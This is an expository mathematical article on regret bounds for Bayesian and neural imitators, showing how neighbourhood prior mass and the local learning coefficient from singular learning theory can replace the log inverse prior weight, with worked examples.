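# The local learning coefficient as a replacement for the log inverse prior weight in guarantees for neural imitators

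## What a prior weight does for a Bayesian imitator, and why a neural network lacks one

In imitation learning, a machine learning system (the imitator) learns to act by observing another agent (the demonstrator). The imitator predicts the demonstrator's actions or acts in its place. Next-token prediction, the task used to train language models, has the same form, with writers as demonstrators and pieces of words as actions. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) treats the two problems together.

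Bayesian statistics gives an imitator an unusually strong guarantee. If the imitator starts with a list of candidate policies and assigns the demonstrator's policy a prior weight w, its probability before any data is seen, then the imitator's total expected prediction error over an unlimited future is at most log(1/w). A neural network has no such weight because its parameters vary continuously, so every single setting of them has probability zero. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models with redundant parameters, suggests the local learning coefficient as a replacement, though whether it is a good one depends on the role the prior weight plays in the Bayesian guarantee.

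### Imitation as sequence prediction

A policy assigns probabilities to the next action. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) let these probabilities depend on everything that has happened so far. They assume nothing about the environment, which need never reset. Their one assumption is that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known countable set, meaning its members can be put in a numbered list, as computer programs can. Each policy π in the list gets a weight w(π) greater than zero, and the weights sum to one.

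The imitator predicts with the Bayes mixture, the average of all the policies. Write π(h) for the probability that policy π gives to the actions in a history h, which is the product of the probabilities it gave to each action when that action came up. The mixture gives the same actions the probability

M(h) = Σ w(π) · π(h), summed over all policies π in the list.

The environment's randomness would multiply every term by the same factor, so the factor cancels, and the imitator can model the demonstrator without modeling the environment. To predict the next action, the mixture averages the policies' predictions, each weighted by w(π)·π(h)/M(h). A policy that has predicted badly therefore gets little weight in later predictions.

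The log loss of a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the action that occurred. The KL divergence is the expected extra log loss from predicting with a distribution q when the actions come from p, which equals Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)) over the possible actions a. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the demonstrator is certain to turn left and the imitator assigns that a probability of one half, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Regret is the imitator's expected log loss over n actions minus that of a predictor that uses the demonstrator's policy.

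### The dominance inequality and the log(1/w) bound

Ray Solomonoff published convergence theorems for a mixture over programs in 1978. The general version below follows Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, and its proof takes a few lines. Let π* be the demonstrator's policy and w its weight. Every term in the sum that defines M(h) is zero or positive, so dropping all of them but one can only make the sum smaller:

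M(h) ≥ w · π*(h), for every history h.

Hutter calls this property dominance. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

ln π*(h) − ln M(h) ≤ ln(1/w).

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the left side is the imitator's total log loss on h minus the demonstrator's. Averaged over the histories that the demonstrator produces, it is the regret. It is also the sum of the expected KL divergences at each step, an identity that Ryabko (2016), in *Things Bayes can't do*, sets down as the reason log loss is easy to study. Writing KLₜ for the divergence at step t,

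E[KL₁] + E[KL₂] + … + E[KLₙ] ≤ ln(1/w).

The right side does not depend on n, so the bound also holds for the infinite sum. An infinite sum of non-negative numbers is finite only if the numbers tend to zero, so the imitator's predictions converge to the demonstrator's.

If the demonstrator's policy has prior weight w = 2⁻²⁰, roughly one in a million, then ln(1/w) is 20 · ln 2, or 13.9 nats. This bounds the total expected divergence between the imitator's predictions and the demonstrator's, however many actions the imitator watches. The expected number of steps at which they diverge by more than 0.1 nats is therefore at most 139. If the demonstrator is deterministic, the mixture loses at least ln 2 nats each time it gives the correct action a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 20 times.

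The argument doesn't determine when those steps occur. Hutter points out that the total bound gives no guarantee about the next observation after a fixed number of observations. A policy may agree with a more likely one for a million steps and then differ from it, and the imitator incurs the error at that point. The expectation is also taken over histories in which the demonstrator acts. An imitator that acts for itself may reach other histories, so the guarantee of Cohen and colleagues also needs the imitator to hand control back to the demonstrator when its leading candidates disagree. As a statement about prediction, though, the bound is hard to improve in general. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* gives examples of classes and weights for which the error bounds derived from it are tight.

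The proof also needs π* to be in the list, an assumption called realizability. Part of the guarantee holds without this assumption, because the inequality applies to each individual history, before any averaging. Ryabko uses this to show that, for any source of data, the mixture loses at most ln(1/w(π)) more than any policy π in the list. But if even the best policy in the list matches the demonstrator poorly, that policy's error remains, and it usually grows in proportion to n.

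### Program length is a choice of prior

Many discussions of this bound describe log(1/w) as the complexity of the demonstrator, a reading that comes from Solomonoff's prior. This prior gives a policy a weight of 2 to the power −K, where K is the policy's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The bound then becomes K · ln 2, and the shortest program for the policy in the example above is 20 bits long. Cohen and colleagues offer a more practical variant, in which the candidates are programs that run in linear time and the weight halves with each extra bit of length.

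Hutter defends this choice by arguing that any other prior that a short program can compute improves the bound by at most a constant. But the dominance inequality holds for any positive weights on any countable class, whether or not the weights depend on program length. With N policies of equal weight, the bound is ln N. The logarithm of the class size plays the same part in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), which bounds the error of an imitator that picks the policy with the lowest log loss. A commenter on the online post *Proof idea* argues for keeping the bound separate from the choice of weights, since the bound is a general fact about Bayesian statistics and program length enters only through the weights. The distinction matters here because a network's prior is the distribution its designer puts on the parameters, and nobody chose that distribution to encode program length.

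### Zero weight

A neural network with d real-valued parameters defines one policy for each point θ in d-dimensional space. A prior over the parameters, such as a Gaussian, is a density, and the sum in the mixture becomes an integral. A density gives any single point probability zero, so the dominance inequality becomes M(h) ≥ 0, which is not a useful bound.

Hutter's one-parameter example of drawing balls from an urn translates directly into imitation. The imitator believes that the demonstrator presses a certain button with some fixed probability θ, and its prior over θ is uniform between 0 and 1. In fact the demonstrator presses the button every time. The mixture assigns probability 1/(n+1) to n presses in a row, so its regret is ln(n+1), which grows without limit and reaches 13.9 nats after about a million presses. If the imitator had instead put half its prior on the single point θ =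 1 and spread the other half evenly, its regret would have stayed below ln 2 (about 0.69 nats), however many presses it saw.

With the uniform prior, the probability that θ is exactly 1 stays at zero whatever the evidence. But after n presses, the probability that θ lies within ε of 1 is 1 − (1−ε)ⁿ⁺¹, which approaches 1 as n grows, for any ε > 0. The imitator therefore learns well, but the probability of a single point can't be used to measure its learning.

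Hutter restores the constant bound by putting positive weight on every θ that some program can compute. This turns the continuous class back into a countable one, but it replaces the network's prior with a different one. Finite precision also gives points positive weight, because the parameters then have only finitely many settings. But with a million 16-bit parameters and a uniform prior, a policy that only one setting computes has a log(1/w) of 11 million nats.

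Many parameter settings of a network compute the same policy, but for most models their total prior probability is also zero, so pooling them does not give the policy a positive weight. *The Zero Set of a Real Analytic Function* (Mityagin, 2015) gives a short proof that if an analytic function (one that equals its power series near every point) is not zero everywhere, the set on which it is zero has no volume. When the KL divergence from the demonstrator's policy is an analytic function of θ, the settings that reproduce the demonstrator exactly form such a set. Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, need not be analytic, and they allow a few exceptions. For example, a single hidden unit with a sufficiently negative bias outputs zero on a bounded range of inputs, so a region of parameter space with positive volume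 computes the zero function. Adding an adjustable constant to the network's output removes this exception.

Some growth with n may be unavoidable. Ryabko (2018), in *Finite-time optimality of Bayesian predictors*, proved that for any class of policies, countable or not, and any rival predictor, some countable mixture of members comes within about 8 log n of the rival on data from every member. He also constructed a class for which no constant bound is possible. The theorem shows that such a prior exists but gives no general method for finding it. For a network whose prior is already fixed, one still has to find the coefficient of log n.

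### Why counting parameters does not repair the bound

Classical statistics has an answer. After n observations one can typically estimate a parameter to an accuracy of about 1/√n. With d parameters, the region around the true point θ₀ in which all settings predict almost equally well has a volume proportional to n to the power −d/2. Using that region's prior probability in place of w gives, in the form Hutter states,

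regret ≤ (d/2) ln(n/2π) + ln(1/w(θ₀)) + ½ ln det J(θ₀) + a remainder that vanishes as n grows.

Here w(θ₀) is the prior density at the true point, and J is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the predicted probabilities respond to small changes in the parameters. (The formula doesn't apply to the button example, which has ln n instead of ½ ln n, because θ = 1 is at an endpoint of the parameter's range.) For a network with a million parameters and a billion observed actions, the first term alone is 9.4 million nats.

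The derivation requires the Fisher matrix to be invertible, and in a neural network it is not. The smallest ReLU network, with output q · ReLU(v·x) for input x and parameters v and q, shows why. Multiplying v by any positive number and dividing q by the same number leaves the output unchanged, so a whole curve of parameter settings computes the same function. Along that curve the effects of changing v and q cancel. Up to a constant factor, the Fisher matrix has rows (q², qv) and (qv, v²), so its determinant is q²v² − q²v² = 0. The term ½ ln det J is then minus infinity, and the formula gives an upper bound of minus infinity on expected regret, which is impossible because expected regret cannot be negative.

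*Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) proves the general case for regression with feedforward ReLU networks: the Fisher matrix is degenerate at every parameter setting in which at least one hidden unit has a nonzero incoming weight or bias. The paper calls a model regular if different parameters always give different predictions and the Fisher matrix is positive definite, and singular otherwise. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are degenerate in the same way on a larger scale. An attention head uses its query and key matrices only through their product, so any invertible change to one can be undone in the other, and the value and output matrices have the same freedom (*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, 2025). The parameters of a head of width 64 can therefore move in 8,192 directions without changing what the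 head computes. Reordering the heads also leaves the function unchanged, but *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) notes that such discrete swaps create no flat directions.

Redundancy also has sources other than these symmetries, and it varies across parameter space, so subtracting the redundant directions from d does not give one count that works for every demonstrator. Daniel Murfet, in episode 31 of the podcast AXRP (2024), grants that singularity would be a boring technicality if these symmetries were the only source. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) gives a simple example of another: when a ReLU unit never fires on any input, its outgoing weights can take any value, but this is no longer true once the unit starts to fire. Murfet and colleagues also report far more degeneracy in small ReLU networks than the scaling symmetry would account for.

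Parameter counting still gives an upper limit, because Watanabe proved that, under realizability, the true coefficient of ln n in a singular model is at most d/2. How far it falls below d/2 depends on the demonstrator, and for a large network the difference could determine whether the bound is vacuous.

A replacement for log(1/w) has to be finite and has to come from the network's actual prior. Like log(1/w), it should also be smaller for some demonstrators than for others. A covering number, the usual tool for infinite classes, doesn't meet this last requirement, because it counts how many policies it takes to approximate every member of the class and so is the same for every demonstrator. The button example suggests using the prior probability of the parameters that predict almost as the demonstrator does. Bushnaq (2025) uses this approach for networks in *From SLT to AIT*, reasoning that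 specifying a point exactly can take infinitely many bits, while specifying a region around it takes finitely many. The learning coefficient measures how fast this prior probability shrinks as the parameters are required to match the demonstrator's predictions more closely.

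## A finite-sample proof that nearby prior mass can replace a point weight

The prior probability of the parameters that predict almost as the demonstrator does can take the place of w in the regret bound, and the proof is nearly as short as the one for a point weight. It is easiest to follow when the demonstrator draws every action independently from one fixed distribution, as in the button example. Let K(θ) be the KL divergence per action from predicting with parameters θ when the demonstrator chooses the actions. The neighbourhood mass V(ε) is the prior probability of all θ with K(θ) ≤ ε. After n actions, the Bayes mixture satisfies

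regret ≤ nε + ln(1/V(ε)), for every ε ≥ 0.

Raising ε increases the first term and lowers the second, so the best bound comes from the ε that minimizes the sum.

### The proof

For a network, the mixture M(h) is an integral over θ of terms that are never negative. Leaving out every θ outside the neighbourhood can only lower it:

M(h) ≥ V(ε) · A(h).

Here A(h) is the average of π(h|θ), the probability that parameters θ give to the history h, over the neighbourhood. The average uses the prior, rescaled to total one there. This is the dominance step again, except that it keeps a region instead of a single policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

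ln π*(h) − ln M(h) ≤ ln(1/V(ε)) − ln(A(h)/π*(h)).

The last term contains the logarithm of an average. Because the logarithm is concave, Jensen's inequality implies that this is at least the average of the logarithms. So −ln(A(h)/π*(h)) is at most the average of ln(π*(h)/π(h|θ)) over the neighbourhood. This log ratio is the amount by which θ's log loss on h exceeds the demonstrator's.

We now take the expectation over the demonstrator's histories. The left side becomes the regret. On the right, the excess log loss of each θ becomes nK(θ), since each of the n actions contributes K(θ). Every θ in the neighbourhood has K(θ) ≤ ε, so the average is at most nε, which completes the proof. *A Layered Simplex Architecture for Large Alphabets* (Feder, Fogel and colleagues, 2026) gives the same argument and credits the bound to *Are Bayes Rules Consistent in Information?* (Barron, 1987) and *The Universality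 Lens* (Feder, Urbanke and Fogel, 2025).

Setting ε = 0 gives the point-weight bound. V(0) is the total prior probability of the parameters that reproduce the demonstrator exactly, and if V(0) = w > 0, the bound is ln(1/w). The button imitator that put half its prior on θ = 1 has V(0) = ½, so its bound is ln 2, as before.

### What changes without a point weight

The inequality holds for every n, with no asymptotic remainder. It doesn't require derivatives, an invertible Fisher matrix or singular learning theory, so it applies to ReLU networks as they are. It doesn't strictly require realizability either. If the best parameters have a divergence of 0.01 nats per action, V(ε) is zero for ε below 0.01, so the bound contains a term of at least 0.01n.

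But this bound holds only in expectation, whereas the inequality with a point weight held for each history. The neighbourhood's expected excess loss is at most nε, but its excess loss on a particular history can be well above that. *The Universality Lens* sketches a version for individual sequences, in which the neighbourhood contains the parameters that did almost as well as the best ones on that sequence. The neighbourhood's prior mass then depends on the data, so it is no longer determined by the demonstrator and the prior alone.

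The bound also grows without limit as n increases whenever V(0) = 0. Given any constant, ln(1/V(ε)) exceeds it for small enough ε, and nε eventually exceeds it for all larger ε. With independent actions the regret itself must grow without limit, because the action frequencies converge to the demonstrator's probabilities, and the mixture gives that event probability zero. The bound grows more slowly than n if every neighbourhood with ε > 0 has positive mass, because dividing it by n leaves ε plus a term that vanishes, and ε can be arbitrarily small. In this average sense, at least, the answer to the question in the title of Barron's chapter is yes.

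### A worked example

Suppose V(ε) = ε² and the imitator observes n = 10,000 actions. The bound is then 10,000ε + 2 ln(1/ε), which is smallest at ε = 2/n = 0.0002.

| ε | nε | ln(1/V(ε)) | Bound in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 0.2 | 21.6 | 21.8 |
| 0.0002 | 2.0 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| 0.002 | 20.0 | 12.4 | 32.4 |

The best bound, about 19 nats, is the same as for a policy with a point weight of one in 180 million. This equivalent weight shrinks as the number of actions n grows. After a million actions, the best ε is 0.000002 and the bound is 28.2 nats, which corresponds to a weight of one in 1.8 trillion. The exponent 2 in the mass becomes the coefficient of ln n in the bound, and the learning coefficient generalizes this exponent.

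In the button example, the bound can be compared with the true regret, which is ln(n+1) under the uniform prior. A parameter θ has divergence −ln θ from the demonstrator who always presses, so V(ε) = 1 − e^(−ε). The bound is smallest at ε = ln(1 + 1/n), where the prior mass is 1/(n+1) and the bound equals ln(n+1) + n ln(1 + 1/n). The second term is always below 1, so the bound exceeds the true regret by less than one nat.

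### From independent actions to policies

The proof extends to policies whose actions depend on the whole history, including observations from an environment. The environment's probabilities depend only on the history, so they multiply π*(h) and π(h|θ) by the same factor and cancel from the ratio, as they did for a countable list.

Let D(θ) be the expectation of ln(π*(h)/π(h|θ)) over histories of n steps with the demonstrator acting. This is the KL divergence between the two distributions over whole histories, and it takes the place of nK(θ). Nothing else in the proof changes:

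regret ≤ δ + ln(1/V(δ)), for every δ ≥ 0,

where V(δ) is now the prior probability that D(θ) ≤ δ.

The environment cancels from the ratios, but it still affects which histories the expectation covers, and therefore the mass. Suppose the parameters affect actions only when an alarm sounds, which happens on one step in a hundred, and that the mass within ε nats per alarm is ε². Over 10,000 steps there are about 100 alarms, and the bound drops from 19.0 nats to 2 + 2 ln 50, or 9.8. *The Universality Lens* notes the same dependence in supervised learning, where the learner doesn't need to know the input distribution but its regret depends on it. If the parameters affect only the first hundred actions, D(θ) stops growing after that and the bound levels off, even though no single policy has positive weight.

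The proof covers an imitator that predicts while the demonstrator acts. If the demonstrator is a driver who never leaves her lane, parameters that steer exactly as she does within the lane, but into a wall anywhere else, have D(θ) = 0. They count fully towards the neighbourhood mass and make the bound smaller. This is harmless while she drives. If the imitator drives, one unlikely action can take the car out of the lane, where the expectation in the proof does not limit its errors. A large neighbourhood mass may therefore mean that the demonstrator's behavior is easy to learn, or that her histories leave much of the policy untested.

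### Bayesian resolvability and the prior mass condition

Cutting the parameter space at a fixed ε is convenient but a little wasteful, since parameters just outside the neighbourhood also help the mixture. The proof works for any reweighting ρ of the prior, and it gives

regret ≤ (average of nK(θ) under ρ) + KL(ρ ‖ prior).

Zhang (2006), in *From ε-Entropy to KL-Entropy*, minimizes this sum over all ρ. The best choice multiplies the prior by exp(−nK(θ)), and the minimum is

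−ln(prior average of exp(−nK(θ))).

Divided by n, this is the Bayesian resolvability (Zhang's definition also has a tuning parameter, set to 1 here). Discarding everything outside the neighbourhood and replacing exp(−nK(θ)) inside it with its smallest possible value, exp(−nε), gives the neighbourhood bound. In the example with V(ε) = ε², the smoother formula gives 17.7 nats instead of 19.0. In the button example, it gives the exact regret, ln(n+1).

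The same trade-off appears in PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the expected loss of predictors drawn at random from a distribution ρ over parameters. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) starts with a finite set of N predictors, where the bound includes a ln N term for finding the best one. For infinite sets, the KL divergence of ρ from the prior replaces that term. If ρ is the prior restricted to a neighbourhood, this divergence is exactly ln(1/V(ε)). The basic PAC-Bayes results differ in that they assume a bounded loss, whereas log loss is unbounded, and they hold with high probability instead of in expectation.

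To get a learning rate from such a bound, we need to know that the prior puts enough probability near the target. A common form of this prior mass condition is V(ε) ≥ e^(−nε). Zhang calls the smallest ε that satisfies it the critical prior-mass radius. At this radius, neither term of the bound exceeds nε, so the regret is at most 2nε. With V(ε) = ε² and 10,000 actions, the radius is 0.0013 and the bound is 26.5 nats, which is looser than the optimum but of the same order.

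Zhang also shows that a small resolvability does not guarantee a good posterior. In his example, the truth is a uniform distribution over a very large set of outcomes and has prior weight ¼. The other ¾ is spread evenly over 2ⁿ distributions, each uniform on a random half of the outcomes. The mixture's regret is at most ln 4, or 1.4 nats. Yet with probability at least 0.39, one of the wrong distributions fits all n observations by chance. That distribution gives the data 2ⁿ times the probability that the truth does, so its posterior weight is three times the truth's. A parameter drawn from this posterior would probably assign zero probability to half of the outcomes that can occur, while the mixture keeps enough weight on the truth to avoid a large loss. Zhang fixes this by raising the likelihood to a power below one when forming the posterior. Resolvability alone then controls the expected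 error of a random draw, measured by a divergence related to KL.

Feder and colleagues apply the bound to modern networks. They call V(ε) the weight of the hypothesis and argue that large networks generalize because this weight varies enormously between targets, whereas in linear models it is nearly uniform. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) calls the negative logarithm of the weight "architecture-based complexity". Feder and colleagues estimate it by replacing the KL divergence near the target with its quadratic approximation, which the Fisher matrix determines. Only the k directions with large enough eigenvalues then count, and the leading terms are (k/2)(ln n + ln d). If k were 1,000 in a network with a million parameters and a billion observations, these terms would total about 17,000 nats, compared with roughly 10 million from counting every parameter.

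In a singular model, the quadratic estimate can overstate the prior mass near the target. If K(θ) = θ⁴ along some direction, the corresponding eigenvalue at the target is zero, so the formula includes no loss of mass from that direction, even though the mass still shrinks as ε goes to zero. The neighbourhood bound itself remains valid.

### Is there a matching lower bound?

No lower bound in terms of neighbourhood mass can hold for all classes of policies. Suppose the demonstrator tosses a fair coin for every action, and the imitator's prior contains only deterministic policies, with each action in the sequence fixed in advance by its own fair coin. The mixture then gives every action probability ½, so it matches the demonstrator exactly and has zero regret. But each deterministic policy gives probability zero to all histories except one, so D(θ) is infinite for every θ, and so is the upper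 bound.

For independent observations there is a near match, on average over demonstrators. Haussler and Opper (1997), in *Mutual information, metric entropy and cumulative relative entropy risk*, study the regret when the demonstrator's parameters θ* come from the imitator's own prior. As Bontemps, Boucheron and Gassiat (2012), in *About Adaptive Coding on Countable Alphabets*, restate the lower bound, the average regret is at least the average over θ* of

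−ln(prior average over θ of exp(−nH²/2)).

H² is the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions for θ* and θ, the sum of (√p − √q)² over the possible outcomes. The expression has the same form as Bayesian resolvability, with H²/2 in place of the KL divergence. For nearby distributions, H²/2 is about a quarter of the KL divergence. If every demonstrator in the class had mass ε², the average regret after 10,000 actions would therefore lie between about 15.0 and 17.7 nats. Both bounds grow as 2 ln n and differ only in their constants.

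The result also covers some non-regular models in which the posterior does not approach a Gaussian. In their longer technical report, *Mutual Information, Metric Entropy, and Risk in Estimation of Probability Distributions* (1996), Haussler and Opper concede that the bounds are too crude to give the exact constants in smooth parametric models. Bontemps and colleagues also derive a version for the worst demonstrator in the class. It uses the number of distributions that can be distinguished with n observations, but that number is the same for every demonstrator.

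The averaging is a more serious limitation for networks, because the demonstrators with unusual neighbourhood mass may together have prior probability zero. Even in the button example, the demonstrator who always presses has probability zero under the uniform prior. Regret for that demonstrator is ln(n+1), while average regret grows as ½ ln n. Such demonstrators don't affect a lower bound on the average, so the coefficient for a particular demonstrator has to come from the geometry of the model around it.

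## The learning coefficient: how fast prior mass shrinks near a singular solution

The geometry of a model around one demonstrator determines how quickly the neighbourhood mass V(ε) shrinks as ε goes to zero. For a large class of models, Watanabe proved that the mass follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln 1/ε)^(m−1),

with the ratio of the two sides tending to 1. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, a positive rational number. The multiplicity m is a whole number between 1 and the parameter count d, and c is a positive constant. When m is 1 the logarithm drops out, so the earlier example with V(ε) = ε² has λ = 2. Halving ε then divides the mass by 2^λ. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, accordingly describe λ as the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small.

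### Three losses on a square

If an imitator has two parameters, each between −1 and 1, and a uniform prior over that square, how fast the prior mass shrinks depends on the form of the KL divergence K.

If K = θ₁² + θ₂², only the center of the square matches the demonstrator. The parameters with K ≤ ε fill a disc of area πε and the square has area 4, so V(ε) = πε/4 and λ = 1. If K = θ₁², θ₂ has no effect and the whole line θ₁ = 0 matches. The parameters with K ≤ ε then fill a strip around that line, so V(ε) = √ε and λ = ½.

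If K = θ₁²θ₂², K is zero when either parameter is zero, so the solutions form a cross. For a given θ₂, the condition K ≤ ε allows |θ₁| up to the smaller of √ε/|θ₂| and 1. Averaging this limit over θ₂ gives V(ε) = √ε · (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)). The exponent is ½ again, but the crossing of the two lines of solutions adds a logarithm, so m = 2.

| K | V(ε) | λ | m | ln(1/V) at ε = 10⁻⁴ | ln(1/V) at ε = 10⁻⁸ |
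|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁² + θ₂² | πε/4 | 1 | 1 | 9.5 | 18.7 |
| θ₁² | √ε | ½ | 1 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| θ₁²θ₂² | √ε(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)) | ½ | 2 | 2.9 | 6.9 |

The cross already occurs in a network with one hidden unit. Bhattacharya, Pati and Plummer (2020), in *Evidence bounds in singular models*, study the network θ₁ · tanh(θ₂x) when the true output is always zero. The network's output is zero whenever either weight is zero. K is θ₁²θ₂² times a positive function of θ₂, and λ is ½, whereas counting parameters would give d/2 = 1.

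### Where the exponent comes from

When K is a product of powers, the exponent follows from elementary probability. Bhattacharya and colleagues take K = θ₁^(2k₁) ··· θ_d^(2k_d) on the unit cube, with a prior density proportional to θ₁^(h₁) ··· θ_d^(h_d). For θ drawn from this prior, −ln K is a sum of independent exponential variables with rates (hⱼ+1)/(2kⱼ), one for each parameter that K depends on. K is below ε exactly when this sum exceeds ln(1/ε). For small ε, the probability of this depends mainly on the variables with the smallest rate, which have the heaviest tails. So λ is the smallest rate, and m is the number of parameters that tie for it. For θ₁²θ₂², both variables have rate ½, and the probability that their sum exceeds ln(1/ε) is exactly the formula in the table.

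Other losses first need a change of coordinates. For θ₁² + θ₂², set θ₁ = u and θ₂ = uv. Then K = u²(1 + v²), and the change of variables multiplies the prior density by |u|. The factor 1 + v² is never zero, so it affects only the constant. That leaves k = 1 and h = 1 for u, so λ = (1+1)/2 = 1, as before. By Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities, a finite number of such coordinate changes brings any analytic K into product form near its zeros, which is why λ is rational. Finding the coordinates for a particular network is hard, and exact coefficients are known only for a few families of models.

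### From prior mass to regret

The resolvability bound limits regret to −ln Z(n), where Z(n) is the prior average of exp(−nK(θ)). This average depends on the parameters only through the neighbourhood mass. Since exp(−nK) is the integral of e^(−s) over all s above nK, averaging over the prior gives

Z(n) = ∫ e^(−s) V(s/n) ds, for s from 0 to infinity.

For large n, only small neighbourhoods matter here, and the volume law applies to them. Substituting it gives Z(n) ≈ c · Γ(λ+1) · n^(−λ) · (ln n)^(m−1), where Γ(λ+1), the integral of s^λ e^(−s), extends the factorial to fractions. Taking logarithms,

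regret ≤ λ ln n − (m−1) ln ln n + C + a remainder that vanishes as n grows,

with C = −ln(c · Γ(λ+1)). At n = 10,000, the exact values of −ln Z(n) for the three losses are 9.5, 4.7 and 3.0 nats. The remainder can vanish slowly when m is above 1. For θ₁²θ₂² the formula without it gives 3.2 nats at n = 10,000, and even at a billion actions it is still off by 0.09.

Watanabe's free energy formula shows that λ ln n is more than an upper bound. The free energy Fₙ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the mixture gives to the observed actions, or in other words its total log loss. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, state the theorem as

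Fₙ = nLₙ(θ₀) + λ ln n − (m−1) ln ln n + Oₚ(1).

Here Lₙ(θ₀) is the average log loss of a best-fitting parameter θ₀ on the data, and Oₚ(1) is a random remainder that stays bounded in probability. The integral above is not enough to prove this, because the mixture weights parameters by their loss on the data, which fluctuates around nK. The theorem assumes independent observations, a compact parameter space with analytic boundaries, a log probability ratio that is analytic in θ, and a prior density that is a smooth positive function times an analytic one. It also assumes a variance condition that realizability implies.

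Under realizability, nLₙ(θ₀) is the demonstrator's own loss, so the remaining terms are the mixture's excess loss over the demonstrator. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) gives the same expansion in expectation with a bounded remainder, so the regret grows as λ ln n − (m−1) ln ln n. For independent actions, this gives the lower bound for an individual demonstrator that Haussler and Opper's average over demonstrators could not.

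### The local version

A trained network sits at one point in parameter space, so Lau and colleagues define the coefficient locally. They take a local minimum θ* of the expected log loss and a closed ball around it in which no parameter has a lower loss. V(ε) is now the volume of parameters in the ball whose loss exceeds that of θ* by less than ε. The local learning coefficient (LLC), λ(θ*), is the unique rational number for which V(ε) follows the law above as ε goes to zero, with its own multiplicity and constant. A smooth, positive prior density would change only the constant. If the ball covers the whole parameter space and θ* is a global minimum, the definition gives Watanabe's original coefficient, which is the smallest local coefficient among the best-fitting parameters.

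For the local free energy formula, Lau and colleagues also assume that θ* is at least as degenerate as every other minimum in the ball. Otherwise, a minimum with a smaller coefficient would account for most of the mass there.

Equally good solutions can have different local coefficients. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) gives the example of a worker who explains her stalled career with a model of her ability and her circumstances. Zero ability fits the data whatever her circumstances, which gives a line of solutions with coefficient ½. An isolated point, where bad circumstances exactly cancel a positive ability, fits just as well but has coefficient 1. The mass near the line shrinks as n^(−1/2) and the mass near the point as n^(−1), so the posterior probability of the second explanation falls in proportion to 1/√n. Jin proves that, in general, the posterior concentrates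 on the best-fitting parameters with the smallest local coefficient.

Any local minimum also gives a bound on regret, since ignoring the prior outside its ball can only lower the mixture:

regret ≤ nK(θ*) + λ(θ*) ln n − (m(θ*)−1) ln ln n + C(θ*) + a vanishing remainder.

The minimum that gives the best bound depends on n. Suppose one solution matches the demonstrator exactly and has coefficient 100, while another is worse by 0.001 nats per action and has coefficient 50. With equal constants and multiplicity 1, the inexact solution gives the smaller bound until n reaches about 670,000 actions. *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam’s Razor*, an online introduction to the theory, plots the same kind of crossover in the posterior of a one-parameter model.

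The LLC doesn't change under smooth, invertible changes of coordinates. Such a change multiplies small volumes by a factor between two positive constants, which affects c but not the exponent. Rescaling ReLU weights therefore doesn't change the LLC, although it can make a solution look arbitrarily flat or sharp by other measures.

The learning coefficient depends on how the model represents its policies. Lau and colleagues construct a one-parameter model with output θ⁸f₁(x) + (1 − θ⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The coefficient λ is ½ for the identity and 1/16 for the table. After a million observations, λ ln n is 6.9 nats for the identity and 0.9 for the table, although the identity has a far shorter program. They suspect that parameters in real networks behave more like source code than like θ in this example, but they offer this as a direction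 for research.

### The regular expansion and the singular one

*Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods* (Clarke and Barron, 1990) found that the divergence between the true distribution and a Bayes mixture over a regular model is (d/2) ln n plus a constant. The volume law reproduces the upper-bound form of this result, the parameter-counting formula that Hutter states. If K is quadratic near θ₀ with an invertible Fisher matrix, the neighbourhood is an ellipsoid, λ is d/2, and C collects the constant terms of that formula. The exact expansion, which *Information-Theoretic Analyses of Two-Level Quantum Systems* restates for a family with three parameters, has ln(n/2πe) in place of ln(n/2π). The upper bound is d/2 nats too high because it replaces the random loss with its expectation.

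In the regular expansion, the prior density affects only the constant, and every demonstrator, simple or complicated, has the same coefficient of ln n. A designer whose prior density is high near the true demonstrator therefore gains a fixed number of nats. In a singular model, the coefficient itself depends on the demonstrator. Consider a mixture of two normal distributions with variance 1, whose parameters are the two means and the mixing proportion. If the true distribution has two components, the coefficient is 3/2, according to *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013), which equals d/2. If the true distribution is a single standard normal, the coefficient is 3/4, as *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (2025) reports. After a million observations, λ ln n is 20.7 nats in the first case and 10.4 in the second.

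*A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* also points out that the coefficient is not a continuous function of the true distribution. A mixture of two components whose means differ very slightly still has coefficient 3/2, even though no moderate amount of data could distinguish it from a single component. For a simpler example of the effect at finite n, let K = θ²(θ² + δ²), with θ uniform between −1 and 1. The coefficient is ¼ for δ = 0 and ½ for any other δ. With δ = 0.01, however, the mass shrinks as ε^(1/4) until ε reaches about 10⁻⁸, after which the exponent is ½. At n = 10,000 the resolvability bound is 2.4 nats, while λ ln n + C gives 0.1. At n = 100 the formula gives −2.2 nats, which is impossible for a regret. The true coefficient can therefore be the wrong number to use at a realistic n, and the asymptotic formula is not a valid bound without its remainder.

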